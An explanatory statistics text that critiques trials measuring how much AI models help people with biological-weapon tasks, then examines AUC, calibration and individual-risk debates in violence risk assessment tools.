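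Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. At the observed baseline, these odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% with the models. The trial was therefore more likely to miss a near-doubling of the success rate than to detect it.

#### The smallest effect that matters

Researchers need an equivalence test to show that uplift is small. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin. They then run two one-sided tests, one against an increase at least as large as the margin and one against a decrease at least that large. If both are significant at the 5% level, they can conclude that the effect is smaller than the margin in either direction. This happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive margins. For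 a safety decision, the test against an increase is usually enough, because a model that hinders attackers is not a safety concern.

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect an advantage and set no equivalence margin. Newcombe's method gives a 90% interval of −8.3 to 5.4 points for their main outcome. With a margin of 10 points, the increase GovAI assumed in its epidemic estimate, the trial would be evidence that mid-2025 models gave novices less than 10 points of uplift on these tasks. It would not support the same conclusion with a margin of 5 points, because the interval extends slightly past 5. The trial also does not rule out a doubling, because the interval for the risk ratio extends well past 2.

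Researchers should choose the margin before they see the data and base it on the harm they are worried about. A 5-point increase might be tolerable if very few people would attempt an attack but intolerable if thousands would.

### The planned outcome and later analyses

A trial with many outcomes may favour the model on some by chance. Naming a primary outcome in advance prevents researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards. Hong and colleagues registered theirs before the participants started. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

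Cell culture was a secondary outcome, and its p-value among all 153 participants was 0.059. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, success rates were 79.7% with the models and 62.5% without, with a p-value of 0.025. Excluding the others can undo the balance that randomization created if different kinds of people drop out of each group. The researchers also didn't correct for testing four secondary outcomes, because they considered each to reflect a distinct skill. Four independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

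The model group succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), which is evidence of a real benefit. But the paper's claim that access to models "did improve" performance on this task is stronger than the main analysis justifies.

After seeing how few people finished, the team fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which shares information between the five tasks, as HiBayES does, and also allows for participants' differences in skill. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. The probability of any benefit is about 86%.

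For the core sequence, the raw risk ratio was 0.79, but the Bayesian estimate is 1.32. The estimate is higher because it shares information across tasks, and the model group did better on the other tasks and on two of the three core ones. This sharing assumes that AI's effect is fairly similar across tasks, which the transcripts give some reason to doubt. Participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. The 1.4 estimate usefully summarizes modest, uncertain uplift, but it was not the planned test and should not replace it.

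The team also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people completed the step in the model group than in the control group. This may be part of what Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, calls "a positive trend". The steps, like those in AISI's simulated attack, are not separate pieces of evidence, but they do show partial progress. If AI helps more novices get past the early obstacles, more of them might finish the tasks if given longer than eight weeks.

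### Trials run by developers

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI ran early studies in which people planned biological attacks or answered questions about them in writing. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. Such trials remained uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one.

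Anthropic describes such a trial in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic calls the trial controlled, but its account does not mention random assignment. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

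The internet group scored 25% ± 13% on average and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but the company judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. The plans in both groups contained critical failures.

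That caution was right because the ratio is imprecise. Anthropic does not define the ± beside these scores. If it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, d is about 2.9 and the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If it is a standard error, d is about 1 and the interval is 0.8 to 7.5. Both intervals include the threshold of 2.8, so the trial could not show that uplift was below it.

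The upper threshold, a ratio of 5, was also impossible to reach in this trial. The group without help averaged 25%, and nobody can score more than 100%, so the ratio could not exceed 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, since the largest possible difference was 75 points. A developer that uses a ratio as a threshold needs to check that the ratio is possible once it knows the baseline.

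#### A trial with 2026 models

Anthropic ran a later trial for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 working hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

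Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group also did significantly better than the internet group. With groups of twelve and six, the 95% interval for such a difference extends about one standard deviation on either side of the estimate. A comparison this small can reliably detect only very large effects, with a Cohen's d of about 1.5 or more.

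Comparisons with earlier trials are even harder. People using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using Opus 4.6, but they had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours. The older model may have been as good, or the extra day may have helped.

Anthropic set an absolute benchmark instead of a ratio. It would consider the result notable if the assisted group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. This avoids the instability of ratios and is closer to the question of whether anyone could carry out the protocol. But it measures how well people perform with assistance, not how much the model improved their performance, so skilled participants could meet it with little help.

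In a second study, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic also calls this an uplift trial, but its account mentions no comparison group. Expert graders judged how much the model had helped, which is weaker evidence than a measured difference between groups. They found no plan that was both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed.

In an outside review of Anthropic's later decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR encouraged the company to scale up its evaluations with people and to work with third parties on new ones. Larger groups would make the estimates more precise, but recruiting PhD-level biologists for days of work is expensive.

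### Users, projects and models outside the trials

The result from Hong and colleagues applies to novices. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, and a trial with undergraduates cannot test that conclusion. Experts may gain more than novices because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, or less because they already know much of what the model would provide. Anthropic's trials with biologists provide some evidence about experts, but only for written plans.

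The novices may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices using the same models. In Anthropic's virology trial, Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than people working with it. Better training for users or better software could therefore raise uplift without changing the model. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better at cell culture, so more use alone may not be enough.

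Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. They did not have to obtain materials, set up equipment, or connect the separately tested steps into one project. Some of these omissions made success easier than it would be for a real attacker, but the time limit and the ban on asking other people for help made it harder. The net effect on uplift is unclear, because AI might help a great deal with buying materials and very little with handling them.

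Trials also take so long that newer models are available before the results appear. Participants in this one mostly used models available in June 2025 and gained access to GPT-5 only in August. The paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. For a newer model, developers have to judge how far its abilities exceed those of the models in the trial, and the trial's confidence interval does not include that uncertainty.

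## AUC and calibration in follow-up studies of violence risk tools

Success rates and uplift estimates describe performance in a test. To check whether a risk tool predicts later behavior, forensic researchers score people with it, wait months or years, and compare the scores with records of violence. These studies measure predictive validity, which is how well a test result predicts the outcome it is used to anticipate.

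### Following people after release

*Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) reports a follow-up study from Zurich. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is an actuarial tool that Canadian researchers developed from the records of 618 violent offenders with mental disorders. It sorts people into nine risk bins, and its manual gives the rate of violent reoffending for each bin.

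The Zurich team started with all 465 offenders supervised by the canton's justice system in August 2000. They kept the 206 men whom they could follow for seven years after release and whose files were complete enough to score. Two psychologists who did not know the outcomes scored the men. Within seven years, 37 of them (18%) had a new charge or conviction for a violent offence, including sexual offences.

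Criminal records omit unreported violence and may omit offences by people who move away. Most of the American studies reviewed in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) had access to only one state's records. Supervision and treatment also affect the results. Courts had ordered therapy for 64% of the Zurich men. If therapy prevented some offences, an accurate forecast of the men's risk without therapy could look too high.

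### The ROC curve and the AUC

Of the 1,000 released prisoners in the earlier example, 500 are in the low band, 300 in the middle band and 200 in the high band. Within five years, 20 people in the low band, 30 in the middle band and 50 in the high band commit a violent offence. An evaluator can set the cutoff for "high risk" at different points.

| Who counts as high risk | Offenders flagged | Non-offenders flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
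|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% | 0% |
| High band | 50 of 100 | 150 of 900 | 50% | 17% |
| High and middle bands | 80 of 100 | 420 of 900 | 80% | 47% |
| Everyone | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100% | 100% |

The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the percentage of people who offend who were flagged by the tool. The false positive rate is the percentage of people who do not offend who were flagged, and specificity is 100% minus that rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. A tool that flags people at random produces a straight diagonal from 0% to 100% on both axes, and a better tool produces a curve above it.

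The AUC, the area under this curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen person who offends scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one offender and one non-offender. The offender is in the higher band in 51,900 pairs and in the same band in 25,200, so the AUC is (51,900 + 12,600)/90,000, or about 0.72. The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

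Writers often confuse the true positive rate with the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who offend. Slobogin describes the true positive rate as the rate at which people designated high risk reoffend, and the false positive rate as the rate at which they do not. If so, the two rates would always add up to 100%, so every point on the plot would lie on one falling line. In the example, flagging the high band gives a true positive rate of 50%, but only 50 of the 200 flagged people offend, so the positive predictive value is 25%. Slobogin's explanation of the AUC is correct. *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* (Laake, Roaldset and colleagues, 2025) contains the opposite mistake. It defines the positive predictive value as the probability of correctly identifying young people who had violent incidents, which is the true positive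 rate.

#### Converting Cohen's d

If the scores of offenders and non-offenders follow bell curves with equal spread, Cohen's d converts into the AUC:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The difference between a random offender's score and a random non-offender's score, measured in standard deviations, averages d. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two scores add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero. A d of 0.8 gives an AUC of about 0.71, and a d of 1.2 gives about 0.80.

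Researchers label such AUC values differently, so the number is more useful than the label. Laake and colleagues count an AUC of 0.714 or more as good because 0.714 corresponds to a d of 0.8, conventionally a large effect. A common scale rates anything from 0.70 to 0.79 as only acceptable. Rossegger and colleagues call their own AUC of 0.72 "modest" in the abstract and "good" in the results.

Slobogin gives the usual range for risk assessment techniques as 0.65 to 0.80, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.5 to 1.2.

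#### When the score precedes the violence

The timing of the scores can change the AUC considerably. *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients* (Coid, Kallis and colleagues, 2015) followed 409 patients after their discharge from secure psychiatric units in England and Wales. It used the HCR-20, a structured professional judgement tool with twenty items, and drew on staff interviews, clinical files and police records. Scores on the tool's five clinical items had an AUC of 0.67 for violence in the following six months and 0.82 for violence in the same six months as the scores.

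The higher AUC, 0.82, does not show how well the scores predict later violence, because some of the violence may have come before the symptoms. Staff interviews and files also informed both the scores and the violence ratings. Coid and colleagues used the figure to look for factors that treatment might target, but a reader who saw only "AUC 0.82" could easily take it for a measure of prediction.

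Short-term tools may still do better than long-term ones, since a person's condition has less time to change. *Short-term risk assessment in the long term* reviews the Brøset Violence Checklist, a tool for short-term prediction in mental health services, and estimates a pooled AUC of 0.83 from 15 studies.

### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

The AUC does not tell a decision-maker how many flagged people will offend. That depends on the base rate:

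positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 75%. If the scores of people who offend and people who do not follow bell curves with equal variance, its AUC would be about 0.83, which is above the usual range. The table shows the results for 10,000 people. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not offend.

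| Base rate | Offenders flagged | Non-offenders flagged | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,250 | 1,750 | 56% | 88% |
| 10% | 750 | 2,250 | 25% | 96% |
| 1% | 75 | 2,475 | 3% | 99.7% |

At a base rate of 1%, about 97% of the flags are false alarms, although the tool ranks people just as well as before. The negative predictive value in the last row is high mainly because 99% of these people would not have offended.

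*Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) tested OxRec, a Swedish tool, on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons. Within two years, 16% of them reoffended violently. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.76 in an earlier Swedish test.

With a cut-off at 10% predicted risk, OxRec flagged 91% of the people who reoffended violently, but also 68% of those who did not. With a cut-off at 30%, it flagged only 6% of those who did not reoffend violently, but just 12% of those who did. The negative predictive value at the 30% cut-off was 85%, meaning that 85% of the people below it did not reoffend violently. The figure for all the prisoners was 84%, so knowing that someone was below the cut-off gave a decision-maker almost no information. The AUC of 0.68 summarises performance across all cut-offs, so it cannot show which errors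 a prison service would be accepting at any one of them.

### Correct rankings with wrong probabilities

Calibration matters when a decision depends on the size of the risk, not only on who ranks highest. A calibration plot puts predicted probabilities on the horizontal axis and the rates later observed on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal mean the predicted and observed rates match, and points below it mean the tool overestimated the risk.

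The expected/observed ratio (E/O) divides the number of offenders a tool predicts by the number who offend. A ratio of 1 means the predicted total is right, and a ratio of 2 means the tool predicted twice as many offenders as there were.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person offends and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The next table shows all three statistics for the 1,000 released prisoners.

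| Forecast for the low, middle and high bands | AUC | E/O | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 10% and 25% | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.084 |
| 8%, 20% and 50% | 0.72 | 2.0 | 0.100 |
| 10% for everyone | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.090 |

Doubling every forecast leaves the AUC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Giving everyone the base rate produces a perfect E/O, even though the forecasts don't separate higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, though it is often listed as a measure of calibration, including in the sentencing review. A low base rate makes a low Brier score easy to get, so the score is hard to interpret alone. It is useful to compare it with the score from giving everyone the base rate.

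#### The VRAG in Zurich

Nobody in the Zurich study fell into the lowest of the VRAG's nine bins. The results for the other eight were as follows.

| Bin | Men in Zurich | Rate in the Canadian sample | Rate in Zurich (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8% | 10% (1 to 38%) |
| 3 | 22 | 12% | 0% (0 to 11%) |
| 4 | 41 | 17% | 10% (3 to 22%) |
| 5 | 41 | 35% | 15% (6 to 28%) |
| 6 | 43 | 44% | 19% (9 to 32%) |
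| 7 | 34 | 55% | 32% (19 to 49%) |
| 8 | 8 | 76% | 50% (20 to 80%) |
| 9 | 7 | 100% | 43% (14 to 77%) |

Reoffending rates mostly rose from lower to higher bins, which is why the AUC was 0.72 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.81). But the Canadian rates were too high for most of the men. In five bins, the Canadian rate lay outside the credible interval, and the average error per bin was 21 percentage points. Applied to these 206 men, the Canadian rates predict about 75 violent reoffenders, but there were 37, so the ratio of expected to observed reoffenders (E/O) is about 2.0.

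The VRAG ranked the men usefully, but its probabilities were less accurate than a single figure for everyone would have been. Its Brier score was 0.18. Forecasting 18% for every man, the actual base rate, would have scored 0.15. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but even using the Canadian base rate of 31% for every man would have scored 0.16. Rossegger and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing the VRAG's score as good overall performance.

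A lower base rate explains part of the error. If the tool separates offenders from non-offenders equally well in both places, the odds in each bin change in proportion to the odds of the base rate:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

For bin 6, this lowers the predicted rate from 44% to about 28%, still above the 19% observed. A higher-risk Canadian sample cannot explain the gap, at least by the VRAG's measure of risk, because 45% of the Zurich men were in the top four bins, compared with 34% of the Canadians. Treatment, policing or social conditions may have differed. The records also differed. Swiss criminal records show a charge only while an investigation is under way, so the Zurich team probably missed some charges that the Canadian researchers would have counted.

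The exact size of the error is uncertain. The sentencing review cites guidance recommending at least 100 people with the outcome, and the Zurich sample had 37. The two highest bins together contained only 15 men. But Zurich was not an isolated case. In the earlier VRAG studies that Rossegger and colleagues list, the reoffending rate in bin 7 ranged from 29% to 80%, partly because the studies used different outcomes and follow-up periods.

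#### Recalibrating OxRec

OxRec also predicted too many offences when the researchers first applied it in the Netherlands, where fewer people reoffended than in Sweden. They corrected this without changing the relative weights of the risk factors. OxRec calculates risk as

risk = 1 − S^exp(L)

where L is the weighted sum of a person's risk factors and S is the probability of not reoffending when L is zero. For violent reoffending within two years, S is 0.68 in Sweden. The Dutch version raises S to 0.78 and multiplies L by 0.76, with a small adjustment for a missing factor. Someone with an L of zero has a predicted risk of 32% in the Swedish version and 22% in the Dutch one. For someone with an L of 1, the figures are 65% and 41%.

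These changes do not alter anyone's rank, so they cannot improve the AUC. They brought the total number of predicted offences into line with the number observed, but the highest forecasts may still be too high. Of the people whose predicted risk was above the 30% cut-off, only 27% reoffended violently (95% interval 23 to 32%).

Recalibration requires outcome data from the new population. If the risk factors have different effects there, recalibration is not enough, and researchers may need to develop a new tool. As far as the Dutch study team knew, other risk tools were being used in new populations without any recalibration.

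### What the larger reviews found

An influential 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples with 24,827 people. Pistone (2012), in *A Critical Review of Research Methods*, responded that psychologists could predict violence better by considering personality traits alongside other risk assessments. The later sentencing review cites the 2012 work to argue that structured professional judgement tools may help identify people at low risk but should not be a key determinant of a sentence.

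The sentencing review covered 11 tools and found 36 validation studies with 597,665 participants. Its main analysis used only the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no involvement by the tool's developers. Their AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, lower than the range Slobogin gives. Smaller studies and those involving developers typically reported higher values, so the lower range is probably closer to what a court or prison service should expect from an existing tool. The reviewers still rated 14 of the 16 main studies as having a high risk of bias, although they noted that the rating method comes from medicine and may be too strict for studies of crime.

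Only 2 of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In a study of 17,455 men, the ratio of expected to observed reoffenders (E/O) was 1.90 (95% interval 1.75 to 2.07), so the tool predicted almost twice as many reoffenders as there were. In a study of 475 men, the ratio was 1.30 (0.87 to 1.96), and the interval includes 1, the value for perfect calibration. For the other tools, the review found no evidence on whether outcomes given a predicted risk of 20% occurred in 20% of cases.

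Newer statistical methods have not solved this problem. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford review with searches up to September 2025, found 38 studies of 40 models. The studies reported an AUC for 29 models (72%), but only 8 studies (21%) reported calibration. AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.98.

The highest of these values are suspect. Half of the models had fewer than ten people with the outcome for each variable, which makes it easy for a model to fit chance patterns in its data. One had an AUC of 0.91 with 67 variables and only 26 violent cases. Only three studies tested a model on data from another place or period, and performance fell each time. In one, the AUC for violence within six months dropped from 0.85 to 0.69 in a new location. Kozhevnikova and colleagues conclude that none of the 40 models is ready for use.

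### The case for the AUC

The AUC is worth reporting because it allows comparisons between studies with very different base rates and doesn't require researchers to agree on a cut-off. It is calculated from the true positive rate among people who offend and the false positive rate among people who do not, so a change in the proportions of the two groups does not by itself change the AUC. Simple accuracy doesn't allow such comparisons because it depends heavily on the base rate.

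OxRec is an example of this advantage. Its AUC for violent reoffending was 0.68 both among Dutch prisoners, with a base rate of 16%, and among people on probation, with a base rate of 11%. At the 10% cut-off, the positive predictive value was 20% for the prisoners and 17% for the people on probation. Someone who saw only the predictive values might have concluded that the tool ranked people on probation less well.

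The AUC can still change between settings, though. Laake and colleagues tested a checklist on 517 young people in Norway, 59 of whom were violent or made threats during their stay. It predicted these incidents well in psychiatric units but not in residential care homes. The base rate also differed, but that alone would not have lowered the AUC. Either the checklist separated violent from non-violent young people less well in the care homes, or the smaller sample there made it look that way.

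The sentencing review concludes that AUCs have very limited practical use on their own, because even a tool that ranked everyone perfectly could attach the wrong probability to its high-risk group. This objection is fair when a court must decide whether someone's risk is high enough to justify detention. It is weaker when a probation service wants to offer 50 programme places to the people at highest risk, because that decision depends mostly on ranking. A separate question is whether any of these group figures gives the probability for one person.

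### The RAGEE reporting guidance

*Reporting guidance for violence risk assessment predictive validity studies* (2014) aims to make such studies easier to judge. Singh, Yang and Mulvey, who wrote it, led the development of the Risk Assessment Guidelines for the Evaluation of Efficacy (RAGEE). According to the abstract, the team found 279 existing guidelines on diagnostic and prognostic studies, most of them written for biological tests and outcomes. They adapted the guidelines' items to risk assessment, and 37 experts refined them over four rounds of consultation into a checklist of 50 items that a study of predictive validity should report.

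The Norwegian study followed RAGEE, and its paper shows the level of detail involved. It reports that ward staff scored the young people after a three-hour introduction, what information they used, and that 0.4% of item scores were missing. It also explains that "violence" includes threats, so the results are not forecasts of physical injury alone. The researchers chose the cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity in their own data, among those with sensitivity above 80%. Because they chose it after seeing the outcomes, it will probably perform somewhat worse on new cases.

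*Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) gives people choosing a tool a shorter list of ten questions about how researchers developed the tool and whether they tested it on an independent sample. Better guidance has not been enough to change reporting. Most of the machine-learning studies in the Oxford review appeared after RAGEE, and four in five still gave no calibration results.

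## From group statistics to a single case

Follow-up studies measure how a risk tool performs across hundreds of people, but a court must decide about one person. In the Canadian sample behind the VRAG, 41 of the 116 people in category 5 (35%) reoffended violently. If a man called Jones scores in category 5, an expert may tell the court that his risk is 35%. Since 2007, forensic researchers have argued about what that statement means and how precise it is.

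### Setting the sample size to one

Hart, Michie and Cooke started the dispute by calculating two 95% intervals for each VRAG category. For the group interval, they entered the category's reoffending rate and the number of people in it into the Wilson formula. For the "individual" interval, they kept the same rate but entered a sample size of 1. The table shows five of the nine categories.

| Category | People | Reoffended | Group interval | "Individual" interval |
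|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0% | 0% to 26% | 0% to 79% |
| 3 | 101 | 12% | 7% to 20% | 0% to 84% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27% to 44% | 3% to 91% |
| 7 | 74 | 55% | 44% to 66% | 7% to 96% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 70% to 100% | 21% to 100% |

The individual intervals were about 85 percentage points wide on average, and each overlapped all the others. Static-99 gave similar results. Hart and colleagues concluded that the VRAG's results for individuals were "virtually meaningless". They thought such tools might still help with low-stakes decisions, such as how often someone should attend appointments, but not with decisions about detention.

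Hart and colleagues admitted that this use of the formula was ad hoc, but the idea behind it is stronger than the calculation. A rate of 35% describes a group in which some people offend and others don't. Jones will either offend or not, so he has no rate of his own. They compared this to a poll in which 54% of 500 voters support a candidate, Smith. The poll is decent evidence that Smith will win. "Smith" is also the best guess about any one voter's choice, but that guess will be wrong nearly half the time.

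Their other example was a card game that the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single deal, the formula gives an interval of 12% to 99%, which they took to mean that the player cannot be confident of winning or losing.

Hart and colleagues also anticipated the reply that 35% is Jones's propensity for violence rather than a forecast of what he will do. They answered that nobody can observe a propensity or connect it to his actual behaviour. Critics who rejected their method would have to accept that nobody can calculate the margin of error for an individual, which might be just as damaging in court.

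### What is wrong with the calculation

Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, point out that a sample of one person can only have a reoffending rate of 0% or 100%. A rate of 35% is therefore impossible. For a sample of one, the Wilson formula gives an interval of 0% to 79% if the person does not reoffend and 21% to 100% if he does. These are the intervals in the table for categories 1 and 9, the only categories where the calculation used a possible result.

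Even those intervals are unreliable. If someone's true risk is 20%, he will reoffend one time in five, and the resulting interval of 21% to 100% will miss the true value, so for him the supposed 95% interval is right only 80% of the time. More importantly, the one person in the sample would have to be Jones, whose outcome nobody has seen yet. The data come from other people, whatever sample size is used in the formula.

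The individual intervals in the table also don't reflect the amount of evidence, because their width depends only on the category's rate. Any category with a rate of 35% gets an interval of 3% to 91%, whether researchers followed 116 people or 100,000. This supports Hanson and Howard's 2010 argument that individual confidence intervals do not inform decision-makers about a tool's accuracy.

The card example confuses uncertainty about an outcome with uncertainty about a probability. The player knows that 39 of the 52 cards win, so his probability of winning is exactly 75%. Not knowing which card will come next gives him no reason to think the probability might be 12% or 99%. A range with a 95% chance of containing a yes-or-no outcome has to include both "yes" and "no" unless the probability of "yes" is at most 5% or at least 95%. Having to include both does not make the 75% imprecise.

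#### The group intervals

Because many of the group intervals overlapped, Hart and colleagues also concluded that the VRAG distinguishes only three levels of risk: categories 1 to 4, 5 to 7, and 8 and 9. But two rates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. The intervals for categories 5 and 7 just overlap, at 44%, yet a direct comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of about 0.006.

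Each interval also uses data from only one category, although the reoffending rate rises steadily from one category to the next. When Imrey and Dawid fitted a logistic regression to all nine categories, the interval for category 5 narrowed to 27% to 35%, and five categories became distinguishable by Hart and colleagues' criterion. This extra precision depends on assuming that the log-odds of reoffending rise by the same amount with each category.

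#### The regression versions

Cooke and Michie tried to put the argument on firmer ground in 2010. They had psychopathy scores for 255 offenders and a record of whether each later received a prison sentence for violence. They fitted a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of reoffending follow a straight line, b₀ + b₁x, where x is the score. They then borrowed a prediction interval from linear regression:

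limits = b₀ + b₁x ± t × √{s² × [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/SS]}

Here n is the number of people, x̄ is their average score, SS is the sum of squared differences from that average, s is the scatter of individual results around the line, and t is a multiplier of about 2. As n grows, the last two terms in the square brackets shrink towards zero, but the 1 remains. The interval therefore stays wide however many people the researchers follow. When Cooke and Michie converted the limits back into probabilities, the interval covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%.

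The formula suits an outcome such as blood pressure, where people with the same score have results scattered around an average. Reoffending is either 0 or 1, and the log-odds line has no such scatter around it. Imrey and Dawid conclude that s has no meaning in this setting, so the interval doesn't either.

Hart and Cooke used a third method in 2013. They followed 90 sex offenders for an average of 4.2 years, during which 16 were again investigated for, charged with or convicted of a sexual offence. They calculated a risk and a margin of error for each man, and almost all the ranges overlapped. Imrey and Dawid examined the published computer code and found that it produced ordinary confidence intervals for the average risk of people with a given set of scores. The intervals were wide because the researchers had estimated the effects of four variables from a sample with only 16 reoffenders.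 With ten times as much data, the intervals would be about a third as wide. The study is a good argument against building a tool from 90 people, but it doesn't show that a tool built from a larger sample would fail.

### Individual and individualized risk

Mossman and Sellke objected in 2007 that the Wilson formula is meaningless with a sample size of one. Hart and colleagues replied that the group interval doesn't describe an individual either, unless the tool sorts people into risk categories with perfect accuracy. Nobody believes that it does, so they asked again how precise an individual estimate is, which was a good question, but they couldn't answer it with their formula.

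Suppose each person in a category has a risk of his own, which depends on his temperament, circumstances and habits. The group's risk is the average:

group risk = (1/N) × Σ (risk of person i)

A group risk of 35% could mean that everyone's risk is 35%, or that it is 5% for half the group and 65% for the other half. Imrey and Dawid call the 35% an "individualized" risk for Jones, a member of the group, because it is the rate among people who share some of his characteristics. His individual risk would reflect everything that sets him apart from the rest of the group.

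Follow-up studies cannot show how widely individual risks vary. Imrey and Dawid imagine two populations in which 60% of people reoffend. In one, everyone has a 60% risk. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If researchers pick two people at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. Larger samples can't distinguish the two populations either, as long as researchers observe each person only once.

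Repeated observations would distinguish the two populations. If researchers could record each person's outcome in five separate periods, everyone in the second population would have the same result all five times, compared with only about 9% of people in the first. Doctors can do this for migraines or epileptic seizures, which recur often enough to estimate a patient's own rate, but courts cannot let someone commit repeated acts of violence to estimate how dangerous he is.

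Hart and colleagues were therefore right that the VRAG does not measure Jones's individual risk. But the range of 3% to 91% does not capture the uncertainty about that risk, which could lie outside the range.

Abandoning numerical tools would not solve the problem. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, describe how evaluators using the HCR-20 score each risk factor as 0, 1 or 2, although its developers thought it made little sense simply to add up the factors. An evaluator who then calls Jones "high risk" has given no percentage that could have an interval, but the choice of factors still rests on experience with other people. Imrey and Dawid argue that courts requiring narrow intervals for individual risk would have to reject every method of risk assessment.

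### Probabilities as a guide to decisions

Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, argues that the dispute rests on a mistake about what risk assessment is for. People usually assess a risk to decide what to do, and they can decide well without predicting the outcome.

He illustrates this with two sisters, Mary and Kathy, who bet on pennies drawn from nine jars. A ticket pays $1 if the next penny comes from the Denver mint and nothing otherwise. One sister sets the ticket's price, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell it. After each bet, their brother returns the penny to its jar. Mossman took the counts from the VRAG categories, so after 618 draws the sisters have seen 41 Denver pennies in 116 draws from jar 5.

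Mary's fair price for a jar 5 ticket is about 35 cents. She does not know what the next penny will be, but if she sold tickets at 10 cents, she would expect to lose about 25 cents on each. If the individual interval described what she knew, prices of 10 cents and 80 cents would be about as defensible as 35.

For a single bet, only Mary's best estimate of the probability matters. She may think that the true share of Denver pennies in the jar is anywhere from 27% to 44%, but her fair price is still about 35 cents. The interval becomes useful if she can draw more pennies before betting. Similarly, a court that required a risk above 50% would reach the same decision wherever the true rate fell in the group interval for category 5. If the threshold were 40%, better data could change the decision.

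Kathy knows that the share of Denver pennies changes steadily from jar to jar, but Mary does not. Kathy uses the pattern across all nine jars to estimate that 16% to 24% of the pennies in jar 4 are from Denver. Mary looks at each jar separately and would price a jar 4 ticket at 17 cents, which Kathy would gladly pay. Both sisters reasoned sensibly from the same draws, but they reached different probabilities because they have different background knowledge.

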